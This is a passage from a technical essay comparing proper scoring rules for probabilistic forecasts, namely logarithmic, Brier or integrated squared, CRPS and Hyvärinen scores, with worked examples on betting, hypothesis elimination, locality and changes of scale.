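| 95% | 0.0050 | 0.0207 |
| 94% | 0.0032 | 0.0119 |
| 85% | 0.0050 | 0.0109 |

When the true chance is 90%, a forecast of 95% raises the expected logarithmic loss almost twice as much as a forecast of 85%, because the loss gives more weight to decision thresholds between 90% and 95% than to those between 85% and 90%. A forecast of 85% also scores better than one of 94%, although 94% is closer to the truth. Machete shows that there is always such a range, in which a slightly closer but overconfident forecast scores worse than a more cautious one.

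The logarithmic score favours caution only within limits. When two forecasts err in the same direction, the closer one scores better under both rules, so if the true probability is 90%, a forecast of 85% beats one of 70%. For a rare event, the cautious error is to overstate its probability. If the true probability is 10%, stating 15% adds 0.0109 to the expected logarithmic loss, while stating 5% adds 0.0207.

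Machete extends the comparison to densities. If q is the true density, the forecasts q(x) + g(x) and q(x) − g(x) have the same expected integrated squared loss, for any error g that leaves both of them valid densities. The expected logarithmic loss is again lower for the less informative of the two, but his proof requires that g(−x) = −g(x) and that q be at least as high at each point on one side of zero as at the matching point on the other. If q is symmetric about zero, the two forecasts have the same expected logarithmic loss for such errors.

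He therefore recommends the logarithmic score for seasonal forecasts of drought in the UK, because water companies that underestimate the risk may do too little to restrict use. For inflation he recommends the spherical score, which divides p(y) by ‖p‖ and favours the more confident of two opposite errors, because he worries that overstating the chance of an extreme rise could cause panic buying. The drought example is persuasive if underestimates do more harm than overestimates. The inflation example is less persuasive, because underestimating extreme inflation could also do harm, and a central bank worried about panic might do better to consider how it announces its forecast.

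### Betting, codes and likelihood

The logarithmic loss also measures how fast a gambler's capital grows. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagines a gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests what she wins. She divides all her capital among the classes, with a share p_j on class j, and the bookmaker pays a_j dollars for each dollar on the class that occurs. If that is class y, her capital is multiplied by p(y)a_y, and its logarithm changes by

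ln p(y) + ln a_y.

The second term does not depend on her forecast, so when two gamblers face the same odds, their log capital differs by the difference in their total logarithmic losses. If the bookmaker takes no cut, a gambler maximises long-run growth by dividing her capital according to the true probabilities, whatever the odds. If she uses p instead, her log capital falls behind by the Kullback-Leibler divergence per bet on average.

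In the rare-event example, suppose one gambler puts 1 in 1,000 of her capital on the event, which is its true chance, and another puts 1 in 100,000 on it. After 1,000 bets, the first has about 37 times as much as the second if the event happened once, and about 0.37 times as much if it never happened. With forecasts of 50.1% and 50%, luck would typically put one gambler about 5% ahead after 1,000 bets, and the less accurate gambler would lead almost as often as the other. A gambler who puts nothing on a possible event goes broke the first time it occurs, which corresponds to the infinite logarithmic loss.

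Kelly stresses that the logarithm comes from reinvestment, not from how the gambler values money. Logarithms of growth factors add up over repeated bets, so their average converges in the long run. As an exception, he describes a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the class with the highest expected return. If all the odds are equal, the improper linear loss creates the same incentive.

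Fixed stakes can also lead to the quadratic score. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the event happens, its price in dollars is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster buys it whenever the price is below her stated probability p. This is the protection problem again, and her expected shortfall compared with someone who knows the true probability q is (p − q)²/2. The quadratic loss therefore suits separate decisions with fixed stakes and evenly spread prices, while the logarithmic loss suits gains and losses that compound.

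The logarithmic score can also be interpreted in terms of message length instead of money. Painsky and Wornell describe −log p(y) as the ideal length of a codeword for outcome y. With logarithms to base 2, the length is in bits, and the excess loss is the average number of extra bits per outcome that a code built for p uses when the outcomes follow q. Over a million outcomes, the bad rare-event forecast adds about 5,200 bits, while forecasting 50% when the true probability is 50.1% adds about three.

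Jewson prefers to justify the logarithmic score by the likelihood, the probability that the forecasts gave to everything that happened. For independent cases, the logarithm of the likelihood is minus the total logarithmic loss, so the forecaster with the lower total gave the observed data the higher probability. The excess loss is the average logarithm, per case, of the likelihood ratio in favour of the true distribution. At that average rate, reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 takes about 830 cases in the rare-event example and 1.5 million for 50% against 50.1%.

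## Whether a score should depend on outcomes that did not happen

The logarithmic loss, like the likelihood, depends on a forecast only through the probability it gave to what happened. The integrated squared loss also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the outcomes that did not happen. Some statisticians and philosophers think this disqualifies the Brier score as a measure of accuracy. Others think a good score should take the whole forecast into account.

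### Local and non-local losses

A loss is local if it depends on p only through p(y). The logarithmic loss, −ln p(y), is local. The integrated squared loss, ‖p‖² − 2p(y), is not, because ‖p‖² depends on the probability of every class. For the case where class 1 occurs, the next table compares three forecasts that all give class 1 a probability of 0.7.

| Forecast | Squared norm | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
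|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.535 | 0.135 | 0.357 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.540 | 0.140 | 0.357 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.580 | 0.180 | 0.357 |

The Brier score is best when the forecaster splits the remaining 0.3 evenly among the other classes. In general, if the forecast gives the outcome probability a, the score is 2(1 − a)² when the rest is all on one other class. Splitting the rest evenly over the other K − 1 classes lowers the score to (1 − a)² × K/(K − 1), which is just over half as much when K is large.

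### Why only the logarithm survives

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, proved that a smooth, local and strictly proper loss must have the form −A ln p(y) + B(y), where A is a positive constant and B(y) does not depend on the forecast. The result covers continuous variables and more than two classes. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, attributes the result for classes to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

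The proof for classes is short. Write the loss as f(p(y)), so that the expected loss is the sum of q_j f(p_j). Starting from p = q, moving a little probability from class 2 to class 1 changes the expected loss at the rate q_1 f′(q_1) − q_2 f′(q_2). This must be zero, because a proper loss has its minimum at q. Hence

q_1 f′(q_1) = q_2 f′(q_2).

With a third class to take up the remainder, q_1 and q_2 can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1. Any two values between 0 and 1 can therefore both be paired with the same third value, if it is small enough, so x f′(x) equals the same constant, −A, for every x between 0 and 1. Then f′(x) = −A/x, so f(x) is −A ln x plus a constant.

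With two classes, q_2 = 1 − q_1, so the condition only links x to 1 − x, and many functions satisfy it. One is the two-class Brier score, 2(1 − p(y))², for which x f′(x) = −4x(1 − x). This expression doesn't change when x and 1 − x are swapped. The Brier score is therefore local for yes-or-no events, where p(y) determines the only other probability. The rest of the discussion concerns three or more classes, or densities.

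McCutcheon shows that the theorem for classes holds without assuming smoothness, as long as the loss always falls when p(y) rises. With two classes, however, a local proper loss can have jumps. His example starts from (1 − p(y))² and adds 3 if p(y) is below 1/3, 1 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and nothing if it is above 2/3.

A formula in Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, shows where the logarithm's locality comes from. For any convex function ψ, the loss

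−ψ′(p(y)) + Σ [p_j ψ′(p_j) − ψ(p_j)]

is proper. If ψ(t) = t², the sum is the squared norm and the whole expression is the integrated squared loss. If ψ(t) = t ln t, the sum is p_1 + … + p_n. So the logarithmic loss also has a term for the outcomes that did not happen, but that term is the total probability, which is always 1.

With the logarithmic score, the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 has to be imposed separately. Park's *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness* gives the example of a person who is certain of each of three rival hypotheses. Her forecast of (1, 1, 1) has a logarithmic loss of 0 whichever hypothesis is true, but a Brier score of 2. The squared-distance identity does not depend on the probabilities adding up to 1, so q has a lower integrated squared loss even than forecasts that break this rule. The difference matters to philosophers who want to derive the laws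 of probability from accuracy, but not to evaluators who accept only genuine probability distributions.

### Locality with derivatives

For densities there is a looser kind of locality, in which the loss may also depend on the slope and higher derivatives of the density at the outcome. Parry and colleagues found that new proper losses of this kind exist when the highest derivative is of even order, but not when it is odd. The best known is the Hyvärinen score, named after Aapo Hyvärinen, who proposed it in 2005 as a way to fit models:

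H(p, y) = 2(ln p)″(y) + ((ln p)′(y))².

The Hyvärinen score's excess loss is the average under q of the squared difference between the slopes of ln p and ln q. Multiplying p by a constant does not change these slopes, so the score can be computed for densities known only up to a constant factor. Parry and colleagues give the example of a normal sample, with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean, in which each value x is kept with a known probability k(x). Maximum likelihood needs an integral that usually has no closed form. Minimising the score gives a simple estimate of the mean, the average of x − (ln k)′(x) over the kept values.

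However, the Hyvärinen score can miss large errors in probability. Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, adapt an example in which the density has one hump on each side of zero and falls to zero between them. One forecaster gives the right-hand hump 99% of the probability and another gives it 1%. Within each hump, their densities differ only by a constant factor, so both forecasters receive the same score for every outcome. Ehm and Gneiting avoid this by requiring densities to be positive everywhere, but two humps with very little density between them would cause nearly the same problem.

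### The argument for locality

Bernardo's theorem does not establish that a loss ought to be local. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, acknowledges this before arguing for locality on other grounds. Bernardo had his own reason, which Ehm and Gneiting quote. When judging a scientist's conclusions, he thought, one should consider "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value". The argument needs three premises:

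- Single outcomes: a score should measure how well the forecast did on the outcome that occurred, and not merely be right on average.
- Irrelevance: given that outcome, it does not matter how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the others.
- Propriety: the score is strictly proper.

The first two imply that the loss is local, and with propriety added, only the logarithm remains.

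McCutcheon supports irrelevance with an experiment in which someone tosses a possibly biased coin and rolls a possibly biased die only if the coin lands tails. The three classes are heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six. Amy states the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and Beatrice states (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), so they agree about the coin but disagree about the die. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier score is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, although nobody rolled the die and the toss provided no evidence about it.

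A defender of the Brier score can reply that the squared norm adds the same penalty to Amy's score whatever happens, and that this penalty is offset on average if her probabilities are correct. In that case, she does 0.005 worse than Beatrice when the coin lands heads but about 0.028 better, on average, when it lands tails. Averaged over all tosses, she does better by 0.005, the squared distance between the two forecasts. This answers the charge of unfairness in the long run, but the defender has to give up the premise about single outcomes, since Beatrice's better score on the toss that landed heads doesn't reflect anything she got right.

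The logarithmic loss avoids the problem because it adds up over stages. The probability of tails and a six is the probability of tails times the probability of a six given tails, so the loss is the coin's loss plus the die's, and the die's loss is included only if someone rolls the die. Brier scores do not add up in this way. McCutcheon compares two forecasters who predict rain in New York and Tokyo and treat the cities as independent. One gives rain a probability of 1/2 in each city, and the other gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. It rains in both cities.

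| Score | States 1/2 and 1/2 | States 1/3 and 4/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, one score per city, added | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Brier, four joint classes | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Logarithmic, either way | 1.39 | 1.32 |

The Brier ranking depends on whether the evaluator treats the day as two questions or as one question with four answers.

Adding a correct forecast of an independent event can change the excess Brier score for an error. Suppose one forecaster states 50% for an event whose true chance is 25%, and another states 25% for an independent event whose true chance is 50%. Each has an excess Brier score of 0.125. If each then adds the correct probability for the other's event, and the evaluator scores the four joint classes, McCutcheon's figures imply excess scores of 0.0625 and 0.078, respectively. The excess logarithmic losses do not change. McCutcheon takes this as a reason to reject Selten's neutrality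 axiom, but it shows more directly that an excess Brier score has a fixed meaning only for a particular set of classes.

### A forecast that missed completely and won

The forecasts in the coin example gave the outcome equal probability, whereas Du considers two normal forecasts that give the outcome very different densities. Forecast A has mean −3 and standard deviation 0.5, forecast B has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the outcome is −4.

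| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Density at the outcome | 0.108 | 0.000000000009 |
| Squared norm | 0.564 | 0.282 |
| Integrated squared loss | 0.348 | 0.282 |
| Logarithmic loss | 2.2 | 25.4 |

A's density at the outcome is about 12 billion times B's, but B has the better integrated squared loss. A's penalty for concentration is 0.564, and its density at the outcome offsets only 0.216 of that because the outcome is two standard deviations from A's mean. B's penalty is half as large because B is twice as wide, though its density at the outcome offsets almost none of it.

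Du calls a score "implausible" if, for every r > 1, a forecast can give the outcome r times the density that another forecast gave it and still score worse. The integrated squared loss has this property and the logarithmic loss does not. The same thing happens with the Brier score for three classes. If class 1 occurs, (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 1.62, while (0.001, 0.4995, 0.4995), which gave class 1 a hundredth of the probability, does better at about 1.50.

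For classes, the Brier score can favour a forecast that gave the outcome less probability, but only within limits. When there are three or more classes, a forecast that gives the outcome zero probability scores above 1, and one that gives it probability a scores at most 2(1 − a)². A forecast that gives the outcome more than about 29% therefore always scores better than one that rules it out. Densities have no such threshold, because a narrow enough forecast can give the outcome a very high density and still score worse than a wide one.

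The importance of Du's example depends on how often such outcomes occur. If A is exactly right, B scores better than A on about 6% of occasions under the integrated squared loss, and on about 1 in 50,000 under the logarithmic loss. But A's average advantage is 0.85 per occasion, far more than its disadvantage of 0.07 when the outcome is −4, so A would soon be well ahead.

The appeal to averages fails, however, if neither forecast is right. Suppose the outcomes come from a normal distribution with mean −4 and standard deviation 0.1. B's expected integrated squared loss is then 0.28 and A's is 0.34, so B scores better on average however much data the evaluator collects. B is closer to the true distribution in squared distance, even though it puts almost all its probability seven units away. Du's objection therefore applies to the squared distance itself, not just to unlucky single outcomes.

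Locality in the looser sense does not remove the difficulty. In Du's example, A has a better Hyvärinen score than B (8 against 47, where lower is better). If B's standard deviation is 10 instead of 1, B's score falls to about −0.02 and becomes better than A's, although B's density at the outcome is only 0.031.

Du recommends always including the logarithmic score in an evaluation, but he does not argue for abandoning the other scores. He adds that differences in the logarithmic score are easier to interpret. An average advantage of one bit means that a forecast typically gave the outcome twice the density that the other forecast did, whereas a difference in integrated squared loss combines densities at the outcome with a term that does not involve the outcome.

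### Eliminating a false hypothesis

Philosophers have a similar dispute about degrees of belief. Many want to justify the laws of probability and the rule for updating beliefs on evidence by showing that people who follow them have more accurate beliefs. They usually measure inaccuracy by the Brier score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, two separate characterisations of inaccuracy from 2010 single out the Brier score.

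In *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, Lewis and Fallis argue that this choice is a mistake, using a case they introduced in 2016. A detective gives Tom, Dick and Harry probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 of being the murderer. Tom did it. She then finds conclusive evidence that clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two, so her probabilities become 1/4, 3/4 and 0. She has ruled out a falsehood and raised her probability for the truth, but her Brier score rises from 1.102 to 1.125.

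The effect lasts longer with more suspects. In the next table, each false hypothesis is three times as probable as the true one, and the detective eliminates the false hypotheses until only the true one is left.

| False hypotheses left | Probability of the truth | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1.030 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 6% | 1.055 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.102 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.125 | 1.39 |
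| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Her Brier score gets steadily worse until the last step. Lewis and Fallis argue that science proceeds largely by eliminating false hypotheses and rarely eliminates all of them. They conclude that a measure that treats eliminating only some of them as getting worse cannot be measuring accuracy.

The effect occurs only if the true hypothesis starts out fairly improbable. With three hypotheses, two of them false and equally probable, ruling out a false one raises the Brier score only if the true one began below about 15%. If all the hypotheses start out equally probable, elimination always improves the score, and Richard Pettigrew has argued on grounds of accuracy that people should start with equal probabilities. Lewis and Fallis reply that an early piece of misleading evidence can push the true hypothesis below the threshold, and later eliminations would then worsen the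 Brier score.

A score can meet their condition without being local. The spherical score, p(y)/‖p‖, is non-local, but it always improves when someone eliminates a false hypothesis, because it depends only on the ratios of the other probabilities to p(y), and elimination sets one of those ratios to zero. But a logarithmic rule can fail the condition if it treats each hypothesis as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the losses. If the first hypothesis is true, eliminating the third changes the probabilities from (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) and raises that sum from 3.80 to 3.89. Lewis and Fallis prove that every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up such losses and treats true and false answers symmetrically fails in some case. The Brier score is one of these scores.

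### Actual and expected accuracy

One reply is that propriety does not guarantee an improvement in every case. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that, under any strictly proper score, updating on the evidence is the policy with the best expected score. The detective does not know who did it, and before she investigates Harry she can expect a large improvement.

| Murderer | Her probability | Brier score before | Brier score after learning whether Harry did it |
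|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 1/7 | 1.102 | 1.125 |
| Dick | 3/7 | 0.531 | 0.125 |
| Harry | 3/7 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Expected | | 0.612 | 0.214 |

Her score gets slightly worse in the least probable case and much better in the other two. This reply rejects the premise about single outcomes and is a good defence of the Brier score as an incentive or as an average over many forecasts, since neither use depends on any one score being right.

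Lewis and Fallis accept the theorem but deny that it settles what the score measures. They describe a weighted Brier score that gives the proposition that squirrels eat nuts a million times more weight than any other. This weighted score is strictly proper, so updating also minimises its expected value, but it is not a plausible measure of overall accuracy.

They also consider whether the detective is simply the victim of misleading evidence, but the comparison with bad luck is weak. Five heads in a row from a fair coin will make almost anyone's beliefs about the coin less accurate, and any reasonable score will reflect that. But five heads favour a false hypothesis over the true one, whereas the evidence about Harry favours neither Tom nor Dick and could not have turned up if Harry were guilty.

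### Whether the spread of error matters

Other defenders reject irrelevance. Lewis and Fallis report Jeffrey Dunn's view that (1/4, 3/4, 0) is less accurate than (1/7, 3/7, 3/7), because the detective's error is now concentrated on one innocent man. James Joyce proposed a principle in 1998 that supports Dunn's view. If two forecasts are equally inaccurate, the forecast halfway between them must be more accurate than either. In the coin example, Beatrice's forecast is halfway between Amy's and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so it must score better than Amy's.

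Joyce's reason was that a random change to someone's beliefs, as likely to move her away from the truth as towards it, should not count as harmless. McCutcheon answers that moving probability from one false answer to another moves her neither towards the truth nor away from it. He also notes that Joyce treated the principle as optional by 2009. For false answers, the principle seems circular.

Practical decisions give a better reason to care about the spread. Suppose each class is a hazard with its own group of users deciding whether to pay for protection, again with thresholds distributed evenly between 0 and 1. If hazard j does not occur, the users who paid for protection against it waste p_j²/2, averaged over the whole group. For the hazard that does occur, the users who went without protection lose (1 − p(y))²/2 more than they would have with perfect foresight, averaged the same way.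 Summed over all classes, these losses equal half the Brier score.

With the detective's numbers, eliminating the third hazard reduces the loss by 0.092 for users concerned with that hazard and by 0.086 for users exposed to the first. But those who guard against the second now waste 0.281 instead of 0.092, so the total loss rises slightly. Probabilities on outcomes that did not happen matter here because people acted on them. Someone who wants to measure accuracy apart from its practical consequences can still object that these losses are the wrong thing to measure.

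Dunn (2019), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, also objects that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others. Eliminating a nearly correct hypothesis could shift most of the probability to one that is badly wrong. Lewis and Fallis agree that this can matter but do not think Dick is any closer to being Tom than Harry is. The objection does not support the ordinary Brier score either, because that score treats all false classes alike, and Dunn himself recommends weighted scores.

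### Ratios and differences

Park questions the claim that the evidence treated Tom and Dick equally. Both probabilities grew by a factor of 1.75, but Tom's rose by 0.11 and Dick's by 0.32. Lewis and Fallis compare ratios. Park points out that if one compares differences instead, the Brier score never gets worse when the truth gains at least as much probability as every falsehood, which is how it should behave.

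This is easy to check. Let s be the old forecast, r the new one and d_j = r_j − s_j. Since the sums r_j + s_j add up to 2,

L(r, y) − L(s, y) = Σ (r_j + s_j) d_j − 2d_y = Σ (r_j + s_j)(d_j − d_y).

If d_y is at least as large as every other d_j, no term in the last sum is positive. Unlike the spherical score, the logarithmic loss passes this test, so it is acceptable on either view.

Lewis and Fallis have a good reason to prefer ratios. Evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, and such evidence ordinarily counts as favouring neither. Park replies that the ratio rule does not account for how much a hypothesis claims. In his example, someone holding a lottery ticket draws a card, and the true hypothesis is that the card is a heart and the ticket wins. Learning that the card is not black doubles the probability of this hypothesis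 and also that of "the card is a diamond". Park thinks the evidence supports the first hypothesis less, because the card's colour has no bearing on whether the ticket wins.

The Brier score seems to support his view. If the ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning, the score rises from 1.369 to 1.485 when the forecaster learns that the card is not black. If the chance is 1 in 2, it falls from 1.094 to 0.875. But the score depends only on the probabilities, so it would change in the same way if the true hypothesis were a very weak claim that the forecaster had wrongly thought unlikely.

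## Changes of scale and nearness to the outcome

The density at a point depends on the unit of measurement, and so do losses computed from densities. Changing the unit does not change which forecast of a single quantity scores best, but it can change which forecaster has the best average over several quantities.

### Changing the unit

If an evaluator multiplies a quantity by c, the density of every forecast becomes c times lower. This divides the term 2p(y) by c. It also divides the squared norm by c, because the squared density falls by a factor of c² while the range of integration grows by a factor of c. Therefore

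integrated squared loss in the new unit = L(p, y)/c,

logarithmic loss in the new unit = −ln p(y) + ln c.

The change of scale multiplies the scores of all forecasts of the quantity by the same factor or adds the same constant to them, so their order stays the same. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares cumulative distributions instead of densities, is in the unit of the outcome and grows by the factor c. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that this behaviour is useful in practice. The same model fits best and the same forecaster ranks first whether wind speeds are in knots or in kilometres per hour.

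### Averages over questions of different scale

The factor 1/c matters when an evaluator averages over several quantities. Suppose the true distribution is normal with standard deviation σ, and the forecast is the same except that its mean is off by half a standard deviation. The excess loss is then 0.034/σ under the integrated squared loss, 0.125 under the logarithmic loss and 0.070σ under the CRPS.

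| True standard deviation | Error in the mean | Integrated squared | Logarithmic | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | half a standard deviation | 0.342 | 0.125 | 0.007 |
| 1 | half a standard deviation | 0.034 | 0.125 | 0.070 |
| 1 | two standard deviations | 0.357 | 2.000 | 0.972 |

Under the integrated squared loss, an error of half a standard deviation on the narrow question adds about as much loss as an error of two standard deviations on the wide one. If the stated spread is right, the wide question never adds more than 0.56 to the excess loss, however wrong the mean. If the questions have different units, the weights are also arbitrary. Recording rainfall in centimetres instead of millimetres gives it ten times as much weight relative to a temperature question.

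In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, Bolin and Wallin (2019) call a score locally scale invariant if a small error in location or spread, proportional to the true spread σ, raises the expected loss by the same amount whatever σ is. The logarithmic loss has this property, but the CRPS and the Hyvärinen score do not. The increase grows in proportion to σ for the CRPS and, when the truth is normal, shrinks as 1/σ² for the Hyvärinen score. They do not discuss the integrated squared loss, but the formulas above show that its increase shrinks as 1/σ, which places it between the logarithmic loss and the Hyvärinen score.

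The differences matter even when every question has the same unit. In spatial statistics, researchers often test a model by predicting the value at each location from the values at all the others. Bolin and Wallin warn that the average CRPS then depends mostly on locations with no close neighbours, because predictions there are the least certain. The integrated squared loss has the opposite bias, towards locations with many close neighbours. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) raises the same concern about averaging scores for extreme rainfall over many locations.

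Another of Bolin and Wallin's examples shows how far a quantity with a narrow forecast can dominate the average loss. Two models each forecast two quantities with normal densities. For the first quantity, model A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and model B has 0 and 0.1. For the second, A has 5 and 0.8, and B has 4.9 and 0.85. The outcomes are 0 and 0.5, so A does much better on the first quantity, and both models miss badly on the second, B by slightly less. B does better under the CRPS and the logarithmic loss, but A does much better under the integrated squared loss, with an average of −25.6 against −2.4. If the first outcome had been 0.05, A's average would have been 14.3 and B's −1.9. In either case, the second quantity contributes less than 0.2 to each average.

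A simulation in the same paper is less convincing. Seven eighths of its 2,000 observations come from a normal distribution with variance 4/7 and the rest from one with variance 4. Bolin and Wallin report that a forecaster who always states the narrow distribution gets a better CRPS than one who always states the overall mixture, 0.54 against 0.55. Scale dependence cannot explain this, because both forecasts are constant and the overall mixture has the best expected score of all constant forecasts under any proper loss. The expected excess CRPS is about 0.017 for the mixture and 0.019 for the narrow forecast, so the reported order must come from the simulation or the calculation.

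An evaluator can remove the effect of units by dividing each quantity by a fixed scale, such as its long-run standard deviation, before scoring. The loss stays proper if the scale does not depend on the forecasts or on the outcomes under evaluation. The forecaster's own stated spread would not work as the scale. If the evaluator multiplied each integrated squared loss by the standard deviation of the forecast, a forecaster who believed in a standard normal distribution would have an expected loss of −0.28 if she stated it honestly, but could approach −0.52 by stating an ever wider normal density.

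For the CRPS, Bolin and Wallin found a way to use the forecaster's own spread without losing propriety. With X and X′ as independent draws from the forecast, their scaled CRPS, written as a loss, is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

The division scales errors relative to the stated spread, and the logarithm penalizes a large spread. The excess scaled CRPS is 0.062 in each of the first two rows of the table. Their general method for rescaling a proper loss requires a loss that is always positive, so it does not apply to the integrated squared loss. *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) examines an intermediate score whose values grow with the square root of the scale, so it depends less on scale than the CRPS does.

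The integrated squared loss does have another property that Bolin and Wallin want, called robustness. For any given bounded density, the loss stays bounded no matter how extreme the outcome is. The logarithmic loss, the CRPS and the scaled CRPS all lack this property for normal forecasts. None of the seven scores they compare is both robust and locally scale invariant. They consider it an open question how to limit the effect of outliers that are large only relative to an unknown spread.

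Equal weight for every scale is not always desirable. Bolin and Wallin mention counts of disease cases by county, where an evaluator may want to give populous counties more weight, and suggest that local scale invariance would remove that weighting. Whether it would depends on the kind of error. If a model overstates the disease rate by 10% everywhere and counts follow Poisson distributions, the excess logarithmic loss is 0.12 in a county with 25 expected cases and 11.7 in one with 2,500. This loss grows in proportion to the population, because the same percentage error is more standard deviations in a larger county. The excess integrated squared loss rises only from about 0.006 to 0.011, so it depends little on population.

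### Nonlinear changes of variable

Multiplying a single variable by a constant preserves the ranking of its forecasts, but a transformation that stretches some parts of the range more than others can reverse it. Suppose the truth is uniform on the interval from 0 to 2, with density 0.5. Forecast A's density is 0.2 too high on the first half of [0, 1], 0.2 too low on the second half, and correct elsewhere. Forecast B's density is 0.3 too high on the first half of [1, 2], 0.3 too low on the second half, and correct elsewhere. Their squared distances from the truth are 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.3² = 0.09, so A is better.

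If we stretch [1, 2] to four times its length and leave [0, 1] alone, all densities on the stretched part fall to a quarter of their previous values. B's errors there become 0.075 over a length of 4, so its squared distance is 4 × 0.075² = 0.0225. B is now better, although each forecast still gives every event the same probability as before.

| Excess loss | A | B | B with [1, 2] stretched fourfold | B with [1, 2] compressed fourfold |
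|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated squared | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.0225 | 0.360 |
| Logarithmic | 0.044 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| CRPS | 0.0033 | 0.0075 | 0.030 | 0.0019 |

The Kullback-Leibler divergence does not change, because stretching divides p and q by the same factor and so preserves their ratio. The CRPS can also reverse its ranking, but here it does so when the evaluator compresses the interval. In general, if the new variable is φ(x) with slope φ′(x), the squared distance becomes ∫ (p − q)²/φ′ dx, while the excess CRPS becomes ∫ (P − Q)² φ′ dx, where P and Q are the cumulative distributions of p and q. Stretching a region therefore reduces its weight under the integrated squared loss and increases it under the CRPS.

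Du compares two forecasts of wind speed, whose cube determines wind power. The CRPS for wind speed ranks one forecast better whenever the observed speed is below 11.5, but the CRPS for the cube of the speed does so up to about 11.9. Between these speeds, the two rankings disagree even though the forecasts contain the same information. Du concludes that such scores are questionable guides to decisions, and proves that differences in logarithmic loss stay the same under any smooth one-to-one transformation.

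The dependence can also be useful. Someone who sells electricity cares about errors in power, so has good reason to score power instead of wind speed. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) computes the CRPS for the logarithm of incidence, so that errors are measured as ratios rather than numbers of cases. This also limits the effect of the extreme forecasts that models often make during exponential growth. The same transformations would have the opposite effect on the integrated squared loss. Scoring power instead of speed would reduce the weight of errors at high wind speeds, and taking logarithms would increase the weight of errors at high case counts. Scoring the variable that users care about therefore does not guarantee that the integrated squared loss weights errors the way they want.

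### Probability near the outcome

Neither the integrated squared loss nor the logarithmic loss rewards a forecast merely for placing density near the outcome. Suppose one forecaster spreads her probability evenly between 21 and 22 degrees, another does so between 30 and 31, and the temperature is 20. Both have an integrated squared loss of 1 and an infinite logarithmic loss, although the first missed by one degree and the second by ten.

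The CRPS tells them apart. It is

CRPS(p, y) = ∫ (P(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where P(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to values up to x, and 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the integrand is a Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome will be at most x. The forecaster with the near miss scores 1.33 and the other scores 10.33. If a forecaster puts all her probability on one value, the CRPS is the absolute error.

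The excess loss follows from the identity for two classes. At each threshold x, the expected squared error is (P(x) − Q(x))² + Q(x)(1 − Q(x)), and only the first term depends on the forecast. The excess CRPS is therefore ∫ (P(x) − Q(x))² dx, the squared distance between the cumulative distributions. This formula does not require densities, so it also applies to forecasts with point masses, as long as the distributions have finite means.

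A forecast can have a better CRPS than another that puts more probability close to the outcome, although Waghmare and Ziegel describe the CRPS as rewarding probability near the outcome. Du points out that a forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome falls at its median, even if its density there is zero. Suppose forecast A spreads its probability evenly over two blocks, from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5. Forecast B is the same shape moved one unit to the right, with blocks from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2.5. If the outcome is 0, A has zero density there, while B has half its probability within half a unit of it. A still has the better CRPS, 0.42 against 0.54, because the CRPS measures the average distance of the forecast's probability from the outcome, with an allowance for its spread, and B's other block is far away. B has the better integrated squared loss, −0.5 against 0.5.

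### A wide forecast against a narrow one

The three scores can also rank simple normal forecasts differently. Suppose the true distribution is standard normal, and one forecast is N(0, 4), with twice the true standard deviation, while another is N(0, 1/4), with half.

| Excess loss | N(0, 4), too wide | N(0, 1/4), too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated squared | 0.066 | 0.133 |
| Logarithmic | 0.318 | 0.807 |
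| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 |

The wide forecast scores better under the integrated squared and logarithmic losses, while the narrow one scores better under the CRPS. Du finds the same difference in ranking for any ratio of standard deviations above 1, not just 2.

The rules for changing units explain why the narrow forecast has exactly twice the wide forecast's excess integrated squared loss but half its excess CRPS. The narrow forecast and the truth have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The truth and the wide forecast have standard deviations of 1 and 2, so they form the same pair at twice the scale, with the roles of forecast and truth exchanged. Exchanging the roles changes neither excess loss, because both are symmetric. Halving the scale doubles the squared distance between the densities and halves the excess CRPS. Du cautions that this does not mean that either score favours wide or narrow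 forecasts in general.

### Kernel scores and added noise

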